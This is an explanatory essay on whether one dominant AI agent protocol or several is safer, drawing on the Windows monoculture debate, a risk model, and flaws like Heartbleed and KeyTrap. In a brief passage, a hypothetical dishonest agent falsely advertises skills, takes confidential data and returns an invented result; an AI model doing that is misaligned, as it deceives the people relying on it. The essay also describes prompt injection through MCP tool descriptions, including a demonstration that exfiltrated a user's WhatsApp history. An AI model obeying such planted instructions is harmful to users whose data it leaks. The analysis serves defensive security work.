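# One Dominant Agent Protocol or Several: The Consequences for Safety

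## What agent protocols are and what it means for one to dominate

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a database, editing a file, sending an email or handing part of a job to another agent. The model only produces text. Software around it turns that text into a request to an outside program, called a tool, and brings back the reply. An agent protocol is a public set of rules for the messages between an agent and its tools, or between one agent and another. The two protocols that matter most in late 2026 are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 for delegating tasks between agents.

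Whether agents are safer with one common protocol or several depends a good deal on three steps in an exchange between programs: a person gives permission, one program checks another's identity, and a program writes a record. MCP and A2A place these steps at different points in the exchange.

### A tool call through MCP

When a person asks a chat application about the weather in New York, the application is the host in MCP's terms. The host runs a separate client for each outside program it connects to. That program is the server, and it may run on the same computer or elsewhere on the internet. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification that took effect in July 2026, the host keeps the whole conversation, controls which connections exist and enforces consent, while each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into the others.

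The client begins by requesting the server's list of tools. A weather server might return a single entry with a name, a description in plain English ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host gives the model this entry. If the model selects the tool, the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The server looks up the weather and returns the result as text, "72°F and partly cloudy". The client passes that text to the model, which then writes its answer.

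Permission comes after the model chooses a tool and before the client calls it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call, and applications SHOULD show confirmation prompts. In technical standards, MUST marks a binding rule, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. A company can therefore ship a host that runs for hours without a confirmation prompt and break no binding rule of MCP. Servers handle identity and MUST have access controls. For remote servers, MCP offers an authorization layer built on OAuth, the web standard that lets a person authorize one service to act on another without handing over a password. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) points out that this layer is optional, although the July 2026 revision tightened its rules. Clients SHOULD log tool use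 for audit.

Every call to any server passes through the host, so a developer can cover all the servers by adding a permission screen or a log there. But hostile text can also reach the model through the host. The model processes tool descriptions and results as ordinary language, alongside the user's request, and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. An attacker who can write into any of that material can therefore plant an instruction that the model may follow, which is called prompt injection. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) recounts a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a tool offering a "fact of the day" could send a user's entire WhatsApp history to an attacker, because its description contained hidden instructions to the model. The attacker doesn't need to own a server,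 since a legitimate tool may return a web page or an email that the attacker wrote.

A hand-written connector that feeds web pages to a model exposes the model to the same trick, so none of this is unique to MCP. But MCP does add one standard field, the tool description, through which whoever wrote the server can address the model directly.

### A delegation through A2A

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route and hands the job to another company's agent, which it has never dealt with before. The planner's software first fetches that agent's Agent Card, a small file kept at a fixed place on the company's website. The card lists the agent's identity, skills, address and login method. The planner then logs in and sends its message. If the request is trivial, the remote agent may just reply. Otherwise it opens a task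 with an ID, and the task moves through states (submitted, working) until it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A completed task produces an artifact, in this case the route.

The planner never learns which model the remote agent runs on, which tools it used or what it planned. A2A's designers chose this so that companies could cooperate without exposing their systems to each other. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the main difference from MCP, where the host controls the servers. An A2A client cannot verify what the remote agent does with the data it receives.

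Permission therefore works differently. When the remote agent lacks a credential or a person's approval for a step, it can pause the task and signal that it needs authorization. The client can answer or refuse. If the client is itself an agent working on someone else's task, it can also pass the request to its own client. Pausing the task does not itself grant permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that began at Cisco, stresses how much A2A leaves to implementers, including what the resulting credential covers, how long it lasts and how it can be revoked.

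Each agent logs in only to the next one in the chain. The card can have a cryptographic signature, but this is optional, and a valid signature proves only that nobody altered the card, as Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide. Whether to trust the company behind it is a separate decision. Every task has an identifier and a history, and A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client see only the tasks it is authorized to see. But when a request passes from one agent to another and then through MCP to a database, each layer keeps its own trace, and somebody has to join them.

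### Why developers converge, and how far they have

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to work with a calendar service wrote a connector for that pair. Connecting N applications to M services this way takes N times M connectors. If each application and service implements a common protocol instead, the total falls to N plus M implementations. For 20 applications and 50 services, that is 70 implementations instead of 1,000 connectors. The saving is large enough for developers to converge on a protocol without being told to. A common protocol also changes the safety problem. With 1,000 separate connectors, someone who wanted a permission check everywhere would have to add it 1,000 times, and an attacker who found a hole in one connector could exploit only that connector.

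MCP has become the dominant protocol for connecting agents to tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in early 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code that implements the protocol in a given programming language), four times the level at the start of the year. One machine can install the same package many times, so this figure measures activity, not the number of agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counted 19,388 public MCP servers in February 2026, offering 177,436 tools. Anthropic's directory for its Claude models lists just over 950 servers.

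In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, where the protocol became part of the new Agentic AI Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation has since grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

A2A took a similar path. Google handed it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into it that August, and the first stable version came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organizations back A2A and describes working deployments, such as Huawei's use of it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. A list of backers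 is weaker evidence of use than installation counts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

MCP and A2A mostly do different jobs. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, and a company may well use both, with MCP querying its own databases and A2A passing the billing to an outside firm's agent. The jobs overlap a little, since some of the MCP tools in Stein's collection exist to contact other agents. Still, "one dominant protocol" is a claim about one job at a time. Using both MCP and A2A does not provide the diversity that matters for safety, because neither can replace the other. For example, an agent that loses its MCP connection to a database cannot simply switch to A2A. Diversity would mean having several protocols in use for the same job, which engineers also complain about as fragmentation.

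### What exactly is the same

Security writers use the farming term "monoculture" for a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects them all. Agents that use the same protocol can share a specification, SDK code, a registry from which they install servers, and a body that decides on changes to the protocol. A monoculture in one of these doesn't imply a monoculture in the others.

The specification is the text of the rules, and everything that complies with the same version of MCP shares it. Versions differ more than their shared name suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake that began every connection in earlier versions.

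Two servers can follow the same specification without sharing any code. The A2A project maintains six SDKs, for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C# and Rust, so a bug in the Python code won't necessarily appear in the Rust code. Maintaining separate SDKs also slows change. The JavaScript SDK reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. The high number of MCP SDK downloads suggests that a great many MCP servers run on the same official code, even though the specification allows developers to write their own.

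A registry is a catalogue through which people or hosts find and install servers, and whoever gains control of one can change what its users install. MCP servers are spread across several catalogues. Stein gathered most servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and another 2,437 from the catalogue Smithery, and put the official MCP registry at about a tenth of Smithery's size. A2A has no standard registry. Use of MCP servers is more concentrated. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google supplied under 5% of the tools in Stein's data but accounted for 45 million of the 78 million server downloads, so a few popular servers may matter more than any catalogue.

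MCP and A2A now overlap only in governance, and only loosely. The foundation hosts both projects, but each keeps its own process for debating changes. MCP has begun to delegate further, and under the process that Model Context Protocol (2026) describes for the July release, optional extensions have their own maintainers and version numbers. Sharing a foundation makes it easier to copy rules from one protocol to the other, including bad ones.

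### Flaws in the rules and flaws in the code

These distinctions matter because weaknesses occur at different levels. An implementation flaw is in one body of code. If a server's developer forgets to validate its inputs, the server violates a MUST requirement in the specification, but other servers are unaffected and the developer can fix the flaw alone. A protocol flaw is in the specification itself, so even programs that follow every rule have it.

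Lotfi and colleagues count an attack as exposing a protocol flaw in A2A only if it works even when all parties obey every MUST and SHOULD and switch on every optional safeguard. In one of their cases, an agent's owner writes the list of skills on its Agent Card, and A2A has no mechanism for anyone else to attest to that list. A dishonest agent can therefore stay within the rules while advertising a skill it lacks, receiving confidential data along with the task and returning an invented result. To fix this, the maintainers would have to change the specification and then wait for implementers to adopt the change.

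A flaw in an official SDK is by definition an implementation flaw, but it affects everyone who built on that SDK, which may be most of the population if the SDK is popular. Prompt injection fits neither category well because the underlying weakness is in the model, though a protocol can make the attack easier or harder.

### What a common failure could now reach

The harm from a flaw shared by many agents depends on what those agents can do. Stein sorted MCP tools into those that read data, those that reason over it and those that act by changing something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads. Acharya and Gupta mistakenly repeat the 65% figure as a share of all tools. Only 36% of published tools were action tools, but developers downloaded them more than the many tools that read data.

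The estimate is uncertain because Stein had download data for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, counted one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, and could not see the ready-made connectors inside products like Claude. Stein concedes that the numbers may reflect what developers try out more than what companies run every day. The upward trend is easier to believe than the exact level, since the rise was even steeper among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Most action tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

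In late 2024, a flaw common to most MCP agents would mainly have exposed data. In 2026, the same flaw could also lead agents to delete files, send messages in a user's name and move money. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether a dominant protocol makes agents safer. Some think it does, because developers can add consent, authorization and logging in one place and protect nearly everyone. Others think it makes agents more dangerous, because a single design flaw or compromised registry can affect nearly every agent.

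## The theory: when shared software makes failures larger or rarer

Security specialists argued over the same choice twenty years before agent protocols existed, when the shared software was Microsoft Windows. In 2002 Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this dominance a danger to national infrastructure. A trade association that had warned against Microsoft's power during its antitrust case published the report that September. According to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004), Geer said he lost his job at a security firm that did business with Microsoft because of the report, but both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in it.

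### The case against a monoculture

Geer and his six co-authors began with the two kinds of attack that can hurt a whole society. One targets something unique and indispensable, such as the computers behind air traffic control. The other spreads by itself from machine to machine until it has reached millions, which they called cascade failure. A government can assign trained staff to protect a few unique systems, but not every home computer.

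A cascade can spread only among victims that resemble each other. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Geer compared it to an epidemic in which each infected computer becomes an attacker and searches for others with the same hole. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves across a network, spread so fast because nearly every computer they reached had the hole they exploited.

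Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means keeping a spare. A backup generator works because two generators seldom break down at the same time for unrelated reasons. But a spare Windows server doesn't protect against a Windows worm, because the worm can infect the spare in the same way. A server running a different operating system would probably survive. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

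The report also called for common protocols. It recommended that Microsoft publish its interfaces and develop new ones with other companies, in the way internet engineers openly draft and discuss their standards. It argued that people stay with a dominant product because everyone else's files and messages only work with it. If the formats are public, rival programs can handle them and users can leave. On this view, one shared set of rules is how a market gets diverse software, and an open specification like MCP's is closer to what the report recommended than to what it warned against.

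The point about redundancy also applies to agents, since a company that keeps a second MCP server in reserve is still exposed to any flaw in MCP's rules. The point about cascades applies only partly. A flaw in a tool protocol can leave a million agents open to attack without letting the attack spread from one agent to another, so the attacker still has to reach each one through a server, a web page or an email. If agents delegate work to each other, an attack can spread between them, because a compromised agent can send hostile text to the agents it works with.

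### What diversity costs

Dave Aucsmith's reply to Geer was mostly about money. He argued that companies standardize on one system because it is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and because they would otherwise have to develop their custom applications separately for each system. He observed that airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as they can, even though doing so would reduce the chance that one design defect grounds a fleet.

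That is a good argument about one airline, but it is weaker as a reply to Geer, who was worried about all of them. If each airline flies one type but the types differ between airlines, a defect in one type grounds only some carriers, and passengers can switch to the others. However, a company that diversifies pays for it while everyone else gets most of the benefit, so companies diversify too little. Three years after the exchange, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that businesses still expected diversifying to cost more than it returned. Agent protocols make diversifying even less attractive, because a company that picks an unusual protocol also loses access to the servers that others have written for the common one.

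Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 paper with six others, had changed his emphasis by 2010. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still accepted that one exploit can affect everyone who runs the same software, but he found three flaws in the analysis.

One objection to comparing software monocultures with crops is that computers differ more from one another. The potatoes that failed in Ireland in the 1840s were genetically identical, while two Windows computers have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Marcus Ranum had already made this objection in 2003. Geer answered in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004) that a monoculture requires only enough machines with a vulnerability in common, and that nobody may notice the threshold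 until they have crossed it. Both points apply to agents. Two MCP agents may have quite different tools and permissions, which limits the harm from a shared flaw without removing the flaw. For example, it might let an attacker read a calendar through one agent and move money through the other.

Schneier's second complaint was that the 2003 analysis played down the drawbacks of diversity, including the extra expertise it requires. One operating system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less expert staff have set up. He also thought that the diversity on offer was too small to matter. Whereas South American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, a company that runs two operating systems gains little over a company that runs one. It may even be less secure, because an attacker can enter through a vulnerability in either system.

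Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, had made a similar point in his 2004 debate with Geer. Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, and its traffic still slowed the network for everyone. Charney argued that if so few machines can do that, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. His argument holds for the harm that infected machines do to the rest of the network, but harm to the infected machines themselves, such as the theft of files, does shrink when fewer machines have the flaw.

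### Whether a set of rules can be a monoculture

Everyone in this debate accepted that computers need some common rules. Aucsmith pointed out that living things differ in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle, by which cells release energy. Computers could likewise vary their firewalls and standardize their interfaces. Schneier conceded that as long as computers have to talk to each other, they will all use standards like TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. He added that different implementations of a standard are good to have but won't protect anyone completely.

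Geer went further in 2004 and denied that a protocol can be a monoculture. If TCP were one, he asked, "why is anything still standing?" His example was a series of attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. SNMP relies on a data format so complicated that almost everyone used the same code to process it instead of writing their own. Geer considered this shared code, rather than SNMP itself, to be the monoculture.

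The example supports his position less than he thought. The specification itself was complex, and that complexity led everyone to use the same code. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) notes that open standards should produce many implementations, but in practice a few programs dominate most devices on the internet. MCP's SDKs are heavily downloaded, which suggests that agents are also converging on a few implementations.

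Geer's denial also covers only implementation flaws. Rewriting the software doesn't fix a flaw in the protocol itself. A new A2A SDK, for example, still wouldn't let an outsider attest to an agent's skills. Geer later stopped drawing a sharp line between protocols and implementations. In *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) list protocols among the things that can become dangerously concentrated, with the Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 as an example.

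Some of Geer's 2004 speech has held up better, including the lesson he drew from the cycle of cell chemistry that Aucsmith also used, which differed from Aucsmith's. The cycle depends on few genes, and organisms protect them more closely than any others. Geer expected working infrastructure to be similar, with no unneeded connections and no careless defences. For agent protocols, this would mean keeping the shared part small and reviewing it much more strictly than anything built on it.

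### Configuration, technology and trust

Whether uniformity helps also depends on the kind of attack. In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and its chief information office asked for advice. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider convened a workshop with 18 speakers from industry and academia. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports their findings.

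A configuration attack exploits a mistake in a machine's setup, such as a service left open. Uniformity helps because experts can work out one safe configuration and install it everywhere. When every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly misconfigure one. For agents, the equivalent would be a host that skips confirmation prompts or gives a server more access than it needs. With a dominant protocol, specialists could write one set of safe defaults, and every host could ship with it.

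A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself, and uniformity makes such attacks worse for the reason Geer gave. But uniformity helps against trust attacks, in which an intruder abuses one machine's assumption that another is reliable. Machines inside an organization's network often trust each other, so an attacker needs to break into only one of them. If they are all different, the attacker can choose the weakest. A planning agent that accepts results from partners on several protocols is exposed in much the same way.

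*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) also considers how attackers would react. Attackers use the easiest method that works, so once uniform settings have closed off configuration attacks, they will turn to errors in the shared software. The paper's answer is to combine a monoculture with automated diversity. Each computer runs the same program, but a tool randomly rearranges details that don't affect what the program does, such as where it keeps its data in memory. An exploit usually depends on those details and so fails on most copies. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. However, the defence doesn't always work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is still a problem for anyone who needs the machine to stay up.

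The advice depends on configuration attacks being common. The participants believed they were but had no data, and they thought the National Security Agency probably had some.

For protocols, the more serious limit is that automated diversity can't repair a bad rule. Schneider's workshop report calls standards "a form of monoculture" and notes that randomizing software doesn't stop attacks that exploit what the interface means. An MCP host has to pass tool descriptions to the model, including hostile ones, however its memory is arranged. The workshop report warned that the long-term threat from standards could exceed the threat from Windows, because standards cross platforms. It still advised the Air Force to adopt them, but cautiously, and to be most careful with standards that let a computer download and run code from elsewhere. Tool descriptions call for the same care, even though they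 aren't code.

### A model with one protocol or four

A small calculation separates claims about the size of failures from claims about their frequency. Suppose k protocols do the same job and each serves an equal share of all agents. In any year, each has a probability q = 10% of turning out to have an exploitable flaw, independently of the others.

The average share of agents exposed is then 10% for any k, because each agent depends on one protocol and each protocol fails in one year out of ten. But the chance that every agent is exposed in the same year is q^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows, while the chance that at least some are exposed is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which rises. The table shows these results and three variations discussed below.

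| Case | Average share exposed | Chance that all are exposed | Chance that some are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One protocol, q = 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two protocols, q = 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Four protocols, q = 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 34.4% |
| Four protocols, q = 15% | 15% | 0.05% | 47.8% |
| One protocol, q = 10%, plus a 5% common cause | 14.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Four protocols, q = 10%, plus a 5% common cause | 14.5% | 5.0% | 37.7% |

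With a single protocol, every agent is open to attack in one year out of ten. With four, that total failure happens once in 10,000 years, but at least one protocol fails about every third year. In most of those years only one fails, which exposes a quarter of the agents. Adding a second protocol makes total failure ten times rarer, so Schneier's remark that two is little better than one is wrong about total failure. He is right that failures of some kind become more common.

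Which pattern is preferable depends on how harm grows with the share of agents exposed. If doubling the share doubles the harm, the two patterns are equally bad on average. If doubling the share quadruples the harm, perhaps because fewer working agents remain to take over from the others, using four protocols instead of one cuts the average yearly harm to about a third. But an agent that supports all four protocols has a yearly risk of 34.4%, compared with 10% for an agent that supports only one, because a flaw in any of the four will let an attacker in.

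A little evidence suggests that harm grows somewhat faster than the number of victims. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite industry figures in which the median incident at a single organization cost $77,200 and the median incident that spread to several cost $999,500, about 13 times as much. Those that spread went from one organization to eight others on average. However, large companies start more of these incidents, and their size may account for part of the difference in cost.

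### Four quantities that decide the comparison

All the probabilities in the table are illustrative. Whether one protocol or several would be safer in practice depends on how much scrutiny the protocols get, whether they share causes of failure, how they are bridged, and how quickly flaws are repaired.

The value of q is unlikely to stay at 10% when the number of protocols changes, because a limited number of reviewers must be split among four protocols instead of one. If weaker review raises q to 15%, the average share exposed also rises to 15%. Total failure remains very rare, at 0.05%, so the main effect is more frequent partial failures.

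Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, also found that the effect of adding software depends on its quality. They simulated attacks on a network of 2,003 computers, starting with one operating system that had a 20% chance of being vulnerable. When they moved about half the computers to another with a 40% chance, the share of applications that the attacker took over rose from 36.9% to 45.1%. Adding a safer browser to a network with a poor one lowered the share only from 40.8% to 38.9%. These results follow partly from the vulnerability rates that the researchers chose, but they show that a second product can make a whole network less safe if it is more vulnerable than the first.

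Attackers also concentrate on widely used software. Geer, Jardine and Leverett describe a formal model of malware markets in which it isn't worth writing malware for Apple's computers until they reach about a sixth of the market. So a protocol with a tiny share might go unattacked despite poor review, though it would lose that protection if it became popular. A dominant protocol has to withstand far more attempts. A defender who stops 99.9% of attacks has a 63% chance of stopping 459 in a row, and less than a 1% chance of stopping 4,608. Better review of a dominant protocol lowers the risk only if it outweighs the extra attacks, and none of these models can show whether it does for MCP.

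A common cause is anything that can make all the protocols fail together. If a common cause has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance that all four protocols fail is about 5%, not 0.01%. The same cause would raise a single protocol's chance of total failure from 10% to 14.5%. Splitting agents over four protocols therefore still makes total failure rarer, but by a factor of about three rather than a thousand.

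*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on the same language model can fail at the same moment on the same input. Prompt injection also exploits a weakness in the models, which is present whichever protocol the agents use. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of the point. They give each agent an independent loss and add a shared loss of size M that occurs with probability p. As the number of agents grows, the independent losses average out to a constant μ, but the shared loss does not average out. In the worst fraction f of years, the average loss per agent approaches Mp/f + μ, provided p is no larger than f. If p is 5%, the average loss in the worst 5% of years approaches M + μ, which includes the full shared loss. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve,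 want limits on shared dependence on any one model. Having more protocols would not reduce the risk from a shared model.

Designers can be a common cause of failure if they make the same mistakes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's experiment, which showed that separately written programs can fail together. Such overlap helps attackers. If ten versions of a program each have a flaw but there are only two distinct flaws among them, an attacker needs two exploits to break all ten, rather than the ten needed if every flaw were different. Chen and colleagues found that the attacker's work falls at an increasing rate as the overlap grows.

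The third quantity is bridging between protocols. The table assumes that each agent uses one protocol, but developers who want access to everything will be tempted to support several. If half of all agents supported all four protocols, the average share exposed would be about 22%, more than double the figure for a single protocol. Software that translates between protocols creates similar exposure, because hostile text can pass through it along with legitimate requests.

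Bridges also affect how far an attack can spread. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the average number of partners an agent has by the chance that a compromise passes to any one of them. If this product, β, is below 1, outbreaks die out in a large population. If it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a fixed fraction S of all agents, where S = 1 − e^(−βS). For example, if each agent has ten partners and a one-in-five chance of infecting each, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of agents. Dividing the population into four isolated groups caps the outbreak at about 20%. The result assumes that agents are linked at random, and the cap holds only if the attack begins in one group. An attacker who starts in all four can still reach about 80%. Separate protocols would work as isolated groups only if few agents or bridges connected them.

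Reducing the chance of infection at each link works with any number of protocols. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the two most effective defences were having fewer exploitable vulnerabilities and enforcing strict access control on each computer, which blocked every call that nobody had explicitly authorized.

The yearly figures in the table leave out how long an exposure lasts, which depends on how quickly systems are repaired. Slammer exploited a hole that Microsoft had released a patch for six months earlier. In his 2004 speech, Geer cited data from the security company Qualys in which administrators patched half of the remaining vulnerable systems in each interval of fixed length, or half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, an eighth of systems are still vulnerable after 90 days, and the total exposure equals about 43 days with every system vulnerable. A half-life of 60 days doubles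 that exposure, so halving the repair time reduces total exposure as much as halving q.

One dominant protocol has an advantage if its maintainers can get a single correction to everyone quickly. The evidence on size and speed is discouraging but indirect. Geer, Jardine and Leverett report that companies with more than 5,000 employees took 157 days longer than small ones to patch three quarters of the flaws that attackers weren't yet exploiting. But this measures the size of the companies installing patches, not how widely a protocol is used, and a protocol can be dominant among small companies as easily as large ones. The delay in fixing a protocol flaw also starts earlier, with the change to the specification.

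## What earlier software and internet standards show

Older internet standards offer evidence on two of these quantities, the causes of failure that systems share and the time people take to repair them. Some standards have many independent implementations, so when someone finds a serious flaw, researchers can check which implementations had it. Others became dominant while still insecure, and their later history shows whether anyone fixed them. The best-documented cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

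### Heartbleed and the libraries that escaped it

Browsers and web servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. Several code libraries implement it, and in 2014 the popular web servers Apache and Nginx relied on one called OpenSSL. TLS has an optional extension, Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends some data and a number giving the data's length, and the second sends the data back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number matched the data's actual length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, give their length as 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the private key that proves a site's identity.

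The OpenSSL project disclosed this bug, Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because the team began scanning two days after the disclosure, when many sites had already installed the fix, and had to infer which of them had been vulnerable from their server software and TLS version.

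Other TLS libraries, such as GnuTLS, NSS and Bouncy Castle, either discarded the malformed request or didn't support Heartbeat. Microsoft's web server, which has its own TLS code, was also safe. The affected and unaffected programs all implemented the same protocol, but only those that used OpenSSL had the hole. That fits Geer's 2004 view that the dangerous monoculture is usually the shared code. It also shows the limits of having alternatives, since perhaps half of site operators had ended up with OpenSSL even though they could choose among at least half a dozen libraries.

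Hardly anyone needed Heartbeat, but 60% of encrypted sites still supported it two days after the disclosure, because OpenSSL enabled the extension by default and operators had to recompile the library to turn it off. An official MCP SDK could create the same problem if it enabled an optional extension by default, since a bug in that extension would affect developers who had never heard of it.

Durumeric and colleagues also reviewed the serious vulnerabilities that OpenSSL documented over 13 years. Two came from weaknesses in the protocol and the rest from errors in the code. If agent protocols follow the same pattern, having several SDKs protects against coding errors, the more common kind of flaw.

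### Two flaws that came with the design

HTTP/2, a version of the web's basic protocol, lets a browser send many requests over one connection and cancel any it no longer needs. The Rapid Reset attack abuses these cancellations, using only messages that HTTP/2 allows. As Vumetric's *New DDoS attack is record breaking* (2023) explains, the attacker sends a request and cancels it at once, then repeats this as fast as possible. A cancelled request no longer counts towards the server's limit on open requests, but the server has already started work on it.

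Kiner and April (2023), at Google, reported an attack that peaked at 398 million requests per second in August 2023, 7½ times the size of the largest attack Google had blocked the year before. The network company Cloudflare saw a peak of 201 million and attributed the attack to a weakness in the HTTP/2 protocol itself (*HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks*, 2023). Google, Amazon and Cloudflare disclosed the problem together on 10 October 2023. They warned that every modern web server was vulnerable, according to Shread's *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* (2023).

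That warning was general, and nobody had tested every server. A flaw called KeyTrap is stronger evidence, because its discoverers tested the affected programs one by one. It concerns DNS, the system that turns names like example.com into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC attaches digital signatures to DNS answers so that a resolver, the program that looks up names for users, can detect forgeries. Each signature carries a short number, the key tag, to help the resolver find the right key, but two keys can have the same tag. The designers didn't want one faulty key to make a site unreachable, so under the standard, resolvers MUST try every matching key and SHOULD try every signature.

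An attacker can exploit this caution by publishing a domain with hundreds of keys that share one tag and hundreds of signatures that match none of them. A resolver that follows the standard then checks every signature against every key. Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, used 582 keys and 340 signatures, which allows 197,880 checks in response to a single request.

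Every tested resolver that checks signatures was vulnerable, and the developers of public services run by Google, Cloudflare and others confirmed that theirs were too. Separate teams had written these programs years apart. The flaw entered the resolver BIND in 2000 and its competitor Unbound in 2007 because both teams had implemented what the standard required.

Differences between the programs did affect how much damage the attack caused. One request disabled BIND for more than 16 hours because its code for choosing the next key was inefficient. It disabled Knot for under a minute and an old version of dnsmasq for two seconds, because their buffers could hold only a small part of the malicious answer. Nobody had planned this protection, and Knot's developers regarded the small buffer as a bug and later fixed it.

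KeyTrap also weakens the argument that a dominant protocol will be safer because more people review it. The rule about trying every key dates from 1999. Engineers had worried about duplicate key tags, and a student had searched for an attack, but nobody demonstrated a serious one for 24 years.

A second MCP SDK could therefore protect some agents from a flaw like Heartbleed, but it would do little against one like KeyTrap. A second protocol might help if its designers had not made the same design choice. Heftrig and colleagues trace KeyTrap to an old internet maxim, "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". The designers of a rival to DNSSEC could easily have followed it too.

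### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

Several implementations help less, even against coding errors, if their programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when aircraft and railway systems began to use N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. Calculations of its benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

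*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the screening wouldn't filter out shared errors. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

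Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the early analysis found that students from both universities had made each shared fault. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected. One explanation they offered was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the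 same places.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had written a small program by a casual process with too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been reported. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which one of the critics had worked on, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson agreed that all these university experiments, including their own, were limited.

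They never claimed that several versions are useless, although their conclusion is often taken to be broader than it was. In their data, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting among different versions greatly reduced failures, but by far less than the theory had predicted.

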